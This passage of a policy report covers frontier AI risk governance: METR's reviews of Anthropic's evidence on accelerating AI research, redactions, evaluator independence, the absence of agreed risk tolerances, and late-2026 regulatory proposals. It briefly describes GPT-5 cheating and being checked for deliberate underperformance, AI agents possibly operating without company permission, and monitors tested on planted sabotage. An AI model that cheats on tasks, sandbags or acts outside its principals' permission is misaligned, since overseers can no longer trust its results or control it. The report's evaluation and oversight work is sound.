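| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is below the threshold. But the earlier period METR used for comparison may already have included some help from AI, which would make the true effect larger. The evidence is therefore too imprecise to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, and whether the company can claim to be below it depends on how much doubt it must first remove.

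Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its July models had crossed it.

### The evidence nobody else can check

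METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

That is a serious reason for withholding the evidence, because if it showed which training methods worked best, publishing it could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But outsiders can then check only the calculation from test scores, not the evidence that mattered most to METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the full case is stronger than the one METR could publish. That may be right, but METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

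METR reduced the problem by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report. A government body with the right expertise could then check METR's reasoning without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

As METR's access has grown, so has the share of its evidence that the public cannot see:

| Subject of METR's review | What METR could use | What the public could not see |
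|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage | The full report, an internal review, interviews and written answers | Small technical passages, and Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist |
| Opus 4.6 report on sabotage | The full report, an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of the report, and the private answers |
| February report, automated research | An internal supplement and private correspondence | The supplement, the survey's full results and the correspondence |
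| August report, automated research, and the wider study | Eleven weeks on site, with internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR judged most of the earlier redactions reasonable. In the Opus 4.6 report, for example, four of the five redacted passages concerned intellectual property or other commercial matters, and METR did not think publishing any of the five in full would have helped the public much.

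### Could Anthropic block a bad review?

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report. It did not use that power, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have had reason to ask why if the review had never appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften its criticism without being asked.

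Anthropic kept its veto for one of the reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. A reviewer with so little access can check an argument's logic but has to trust the company about the facts.

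Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced much closer access for METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

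The new terms should help, but how much depends on how narrow the categories are in practice. A broader rule applied to METR's November publications, allowing Anthropic to redact any information that was not already public.

### How independent is METR?

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. METR took no payment for the November study, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

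Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a sufficient check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people they audited. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

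METR's published findings are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and it questioned whether Anthropic had understated its progress in August. But the objection about power remains. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners over their conclusions, and their agency can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

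Anthropic also chooses its reviewers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested its own outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. A reviewer chosen by the trust would at least not depend on the managers who wrote the report for access. Anthropic has started using other evaluators, including SecureBio, which could examine the biological risks that METR lacks the expertise to judge.

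### Reviews of other developers

METR has also assessed OpenAI's models, but mostly by running its own tests rather than reviewing an argument OpenAI had published. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its pre-release assessment of GPT-5. METR used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning. This helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about factors that could have made the results misleading. METR later tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

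This approach avoids the main problem with the review of Opus 4.6, because the evidence exists when the company makes its decision. It also lets METR choose the questions. But OpenAI does not have to commit to a detailed argument that outsiders can criticise.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents inside each company could start operating without the company's permission. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. Assessing several developers on the same question makes it easier to see whether one of them is unusually careless.

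A company that publishes its full argument gives critics more to find fault with. Anthropic has had to correct a survey result and lower its confidence in an old rating. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether rivals' filters have similar gaps.

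## Why is there no agreed standard?

Researchers offer six explanations for the lack of an agreed standard. People disagree about how much risk is worth taking, estimates of the risk are too uncertain, and models change faster than anyone can write standards. Companies also keep key evidence private, competition puts more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and no single body has authority over every developer. All six are at least partly true, but some explain why nobody can check whether a limit is met, while others explain why nobody has set one.

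### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement about values explains why a limit on AI risk would be controversial, but it is a weaker explanation for why there isn't one. Someone who expects AI to cure their illness may accept a chance of disaster that their neighbour would refuse. People disagreed about nuclear power too, and British regulators still published limits after the Sizewell B inquiry.

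Uncertainty better explains the lack of an agreed standard. The high estimate of losses from AI-assisted ransomware was about 200 times the low one, and the AI capabilities that such estimates depend on are changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A company can decide how much risk it would tolerate without knowing how much it is taking. Uncertainty about the actual risk mainly prevents anyone from checking whether the company has kept to its limit, which makes regulators reluctant to impose one.

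Four sets of rules show how authority and measurement combine:

| Rules | Who can enforce them | Can anyone estimate the harm? | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles on nuclear accidents | A national regulator | Partly, from the reliability of individual safety systems | Yes |
| Chinese requirements on chatbots' answers | National authorities | Yes, by reading a sample of answers | Yes |
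| EU Code of Practice, on catastrophic risks | The AI Office | Only very roughly | No |
| Seoul commitments, on catastrophic risks | Nobody | Only very roughly | No |

The two sets of rules that include a numerical limit both have an enforcer and a usable way to estimate the harm. The EU has an enforcer but only rough estimates, and it asks companies to justify their own limits instead. So having an enforcer doesn't seem to be enough to produce a numerical limit. But four cases can't prove much, and none of them has good estimates without an enforcer, so we can't tell from them whether companies would agree on a limit by themselves.

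### Speed and secrecy

Between April and December 2026, models went from defeating AISI's weakly defended test network to defeating its hardest one. Legislators can't easily match that pace. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is more than twice as long as the models' progress took.

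Rapid change is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a weaker reason not to set a tolerance. When the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance in 2024, it kept the limit of one in a billion flight-hours, even though aircraft had changed a great deal.

Secrecy mostly affects the standard of evidence, because researchers can't agree on what counts as adequate proof if they have never seen the proof companies rely on. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Governments withhold information too, as when the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Companies that receive such a framework can follow it, but other countries can't adopt it and outside researchers can't check it for mistakes.

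Some of this secrecy is a choice. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text, although this showed competitors more about its progress. Anthropic published its own record within weeks.

Companies can also show private evidence to outsiders who then publish their conclusions. Apollo Research proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators inside a company should try to verify or falsify its specific safety claims and report the results publicly. An evaluator could test the claim "our monitoring covers every training run" by looking for a run it missed. The claim "the remaining risk is acceptable" is much harder to falsify, because the company has not said what would make it false.

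Evaluators are starting work before anyone has answered these questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Because no standards exist yet, the auditors may have to choose their own or accept the company's.

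### Competition and jurisdiction

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

Two competing companies might both rather keep a strict limit than both abandon it. But if only one keeps the limit, it loses customers and the public still faces the risk from its rival. Each company may then abandon a limit that both want. Over 1,000 employees of frontier developers want help with this problem. They signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, which means deliberately controlling its speed.

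Competition explains why companies avoid strict limits better than it explains why they avoid stating any limit. A company that published the tolerance it already uses might face criticism or legal trouble, but it would not have to delay any models, and rivals would gain little. Consulting the public about a tolerance would also put a company at little disadvantage, yet only one of the 12 companies SaferAI assessed got any credit for seeking outside guidance.

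For governments, the difficulty is that many of the companies are abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons, notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. AISI can test models only with the companies' cooperation. It has no power to require access to a model before release, or to make a company act when they disagree about safety.

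The lack of a world authority is a weaker excuse for the United States, where several leading developers are based. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that limits on American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying, and the researchers call their proposals tentative.

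### What kind of problem is it?

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of frontier AI risk management into three classes. In the first, scientists lack a consensus. In the second, AI practice conflicts with or challenges established risk management. In the third, people agree on what to do but fail to do it well.

The class matters because each calls for a different response. More research could help where scientists disagree. Where AI practice conflicts with established methods, someone has to decide which should change. And where people don't do what they already agree on, they may need incentives or enforcement more than another study. Ziosi and colleagues don't propose specific solutions themselves, but they do suggest who is best placed to work on each problem:

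| Open problem | Class | Who should work on it |
|---|---|---|
| How to tie criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms | Conflict with established practice | Developers, standards bodies, researchers, affected members of the public |
| How to compare risks and track their total when companies measure them differently | Failure to apply what is agreed | Developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies, intergovernmental bodies |
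| How to weigh competing goals when deciding whether to release a model | Conflict with established practice | Developers, researchers in decision theory and ethics, risk management experts |

A risk tolerance belongs in the first row. Established practice defines acceptable risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that using these thresholds makes safeguards harder to justify, because the safeguards aren't tied to a particular accident. They list ten open problems in the planning stage, when an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria, and attribute none of them to a lack of scientific consensus.

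If the main obstacle is a conflict between two practices rather than immature science, waiting for better science won't remove it. This weakens a common excuse developers give for not yet stating a risk tolerance.

The classes overlap, however. Developers use capability thresholds largely because nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, which is a scientific problem. Better estimates would make it easier for developers to adopt the older practice. Setting acceptance criteria therefore requires both research and a decision, although the decision can be made before the research is finished.

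The problem in the second row should be easier to fix, because developers could agree on a common baseline without any scientific advance. OpenAI already uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for judging how much its models help with weapons, and other companies could use the same year.

### Who should decide?

Developers know the most about their models and can change a limit within days if a test reveals something alarming. But they profit from a release, while most of the people it could harm have no say. A company's own perspective is too narrow. For example, one established method, risk-bearing capacity, sets the limit at the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A rich company might survive an accident that killed 1,000 strangers, so by this measure the accident could be tolerable.

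Some people in the industry accept the objection. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for democratically accountable standards to replace this private system.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, because voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf. The first of the ten gaps it lists in the UK's approach is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

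Governments aren't neutral, because they want the economic growth and military power that AI may bring. A government that fears a rival may accept more risk than its citizens would. Governments may also lack the expertise to challenge a company's estimates.

Standards bodies are well suited to writing a standard of evidence because they can bring together companies, officials and researchers from many countries, and they already have methods for defining terms and tests. They have a weaker claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because their members are not elected and ISO/IEC Guide 51 itself bases that decision on the values of society.

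Public panels would involve the people who bear the risk and have no product to sell. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input into risk criteria, including panels that bring together different groups, but find that systematic methods for involving affected people are still limited or underused.

A panel's answer might depend heavily on the wording of the question. Its members might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year but reject a 1% chance over a century, which is almost exactly the same risk. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking the question in several ways and having the panel reconcile its answers.

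Several of these groups could share the choice. In British nuclear safety, a public inquiry led to the limits, a regulator applies them and operators supply the evidence. For AI, a public process could similarly set the tolerance, while a regulator applies it and standards bodies define the tests.

### Is it too early?

Opponents of early standards worry that they would lock in poor measures. If a law had named ExploitBench as its test of hacking ability, the test would already need replacing, because GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Raman and colleagues' proposed limit on a model's ability to recognise tests might rule out many current models. An outdated measure can also be hard to remove, because companies that have built their procedures around it have reason to defend it.

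Supporters of early standards reply that companies already accept some risk each time they release a model, so waiting leaves their unstated tolerances in force. Lehane argues that no first step will be perfect but that "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one." OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends adopting safeguards that already have consensus, then strengthening the rules as capabilities change.

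Legislating only what everyone accepts works better for safeguards than for risk tolerances. Most experts might agree today that companies should monitor their AI agents, and a law could require it. Experts have no comparable consensus on an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, so such legislation would not set a tolerance.

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher known for work at OpenAI, blamed safety advocates for the lack of an agreed standard, saying they had failed to produce usable ones. The criticism has some merit, since many proposals describe a process without giving a number, and the paper by Ziosi and colleagues lists problems without solving them.

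But advocates have produced more than the charge implies. Koessler and colleagues explained in 2024 how a company could derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold, and Raman and colleagues published figures for weapons in 2025. Those figures have serious weaknesses, but a developer could have published better ones. Outsiders can't easily write a usable standard without the private test results that would show whether it works. Developers have those results, and no leading developer has published a tolerance for catastrophe.

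A standard that separates the risk tolerance from the tests would resolve much of the dispute over timing. A legislature could set a tolerance that stays in force for ten years and let a regulator replace the tests every six months. The regulator would still have to justify its tests, since a bad one could make a dangerous model appear to meet the tolerance.

### The proposals of late 2026

Four proposals appeared within a few weeks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal for US policy, dates from November. OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on 30 November. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to the measure behind OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Microsoft's plan for governments, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026),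 followed in December.

| Proposal | Acceptable level of risk | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No figure, and the limits would apply to capability | Developers must show "sufficient" safeguards before passing each limit |
| Kaplan | A description: no recursive self-improvement without human oversight | A critique of one measure of capability |
| Microsoft | Governments would set legal limits | Mandatory government tests, and evidence standards that work across countries |
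| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No figure, but federal agencies would set hazard levels | Federal examiners would check safeguards from inside companies |

### A limit on text prediction

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

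OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what came next. Perplexity is e^loss.

If a model gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

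Perplexity has an advantage over the computation used in training, which California's law counts. A company that learns to train the same model with half the computation could fall below the law's threshold, even though the model's capability and perplexity would stay the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar argument from a commenter at METR, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone.

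Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. But a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

The third drawback could defeat the purpose of the limit. A company that had reached the limit on loss could keep using reinforcement learning to make its model better at hacking, and the measured loss would not change.

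Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, because two models with the same perplexity could have very different safeguards, and one might be available to everyone while the other ran only in a secure laboratory. OpenAI's second principle partly addresses this by making progress depend on safeguards. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

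That milestone could become a standard of evidence if someone defined it. For example, a company might have to show that its monitoring misses fewer than 1% of planted sabotage attempts. By the rule of three, the monitoring would need to catch about 300 attempts in a row, and the attempts would have to resemble what a misaligned model might do.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, because each company could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. It would be less fair if companies agreed on a number for the first limit and let someone else check compliance.

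### Government tests and hazard levels

Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also asks for graduated limits on AI that does AI research by itself. Governments would get the authority in advance to respond to other dangerous capabilities, first by demanding more information and tests, and at most by restricting access to computing power.

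The request for evidence standards that several countries recognise may be the most useful part for safety cases, because countries could share evidence without sharing a tolerance. If one government accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and another only 1 in a million, both could use the same test report, although the second would probably ask for more evidence. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry practices. This would save time, but it could also turn those practices into legal requirements before anyone has shown that they are good enough.

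*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes furthest towards a common unit. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies set AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

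One proposal is a scale of hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories that the US government uses for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Such scales sort dangers and match each with precautions. They don't specify how likely an accident may be once the precautions are in place, so a hazard level is closer to a capability threshold than to a risk threshold. Unlike with today's thresholds, the government would set the levels and every company would use the same ones.

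Companies might game the scale. Ziosi and colleagues warn that organisations can exploit classification schemes by adjusting their systems or descriptions to reach a category with lighter requirements. An examiner with access to the model could catch some of this. The agencies could also publish the risk they expect to remain at each level. A company just below a boundary would then have to show both that its model belonged in the lower category and that the model's remaining risk was within the published figure.

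Congress has three bills that would give someone the power to enforce a standard. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ mainly in who sets the standard and who does the testing:

| Bill | Safety standards | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies |
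| MONITOR Act | A licence required before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standards | Independent organisations |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, long before most of its other measures. The Commerce Secretary could therefore have to decide whether a model was too dangerous before the government had finished writing the standard for judging it.
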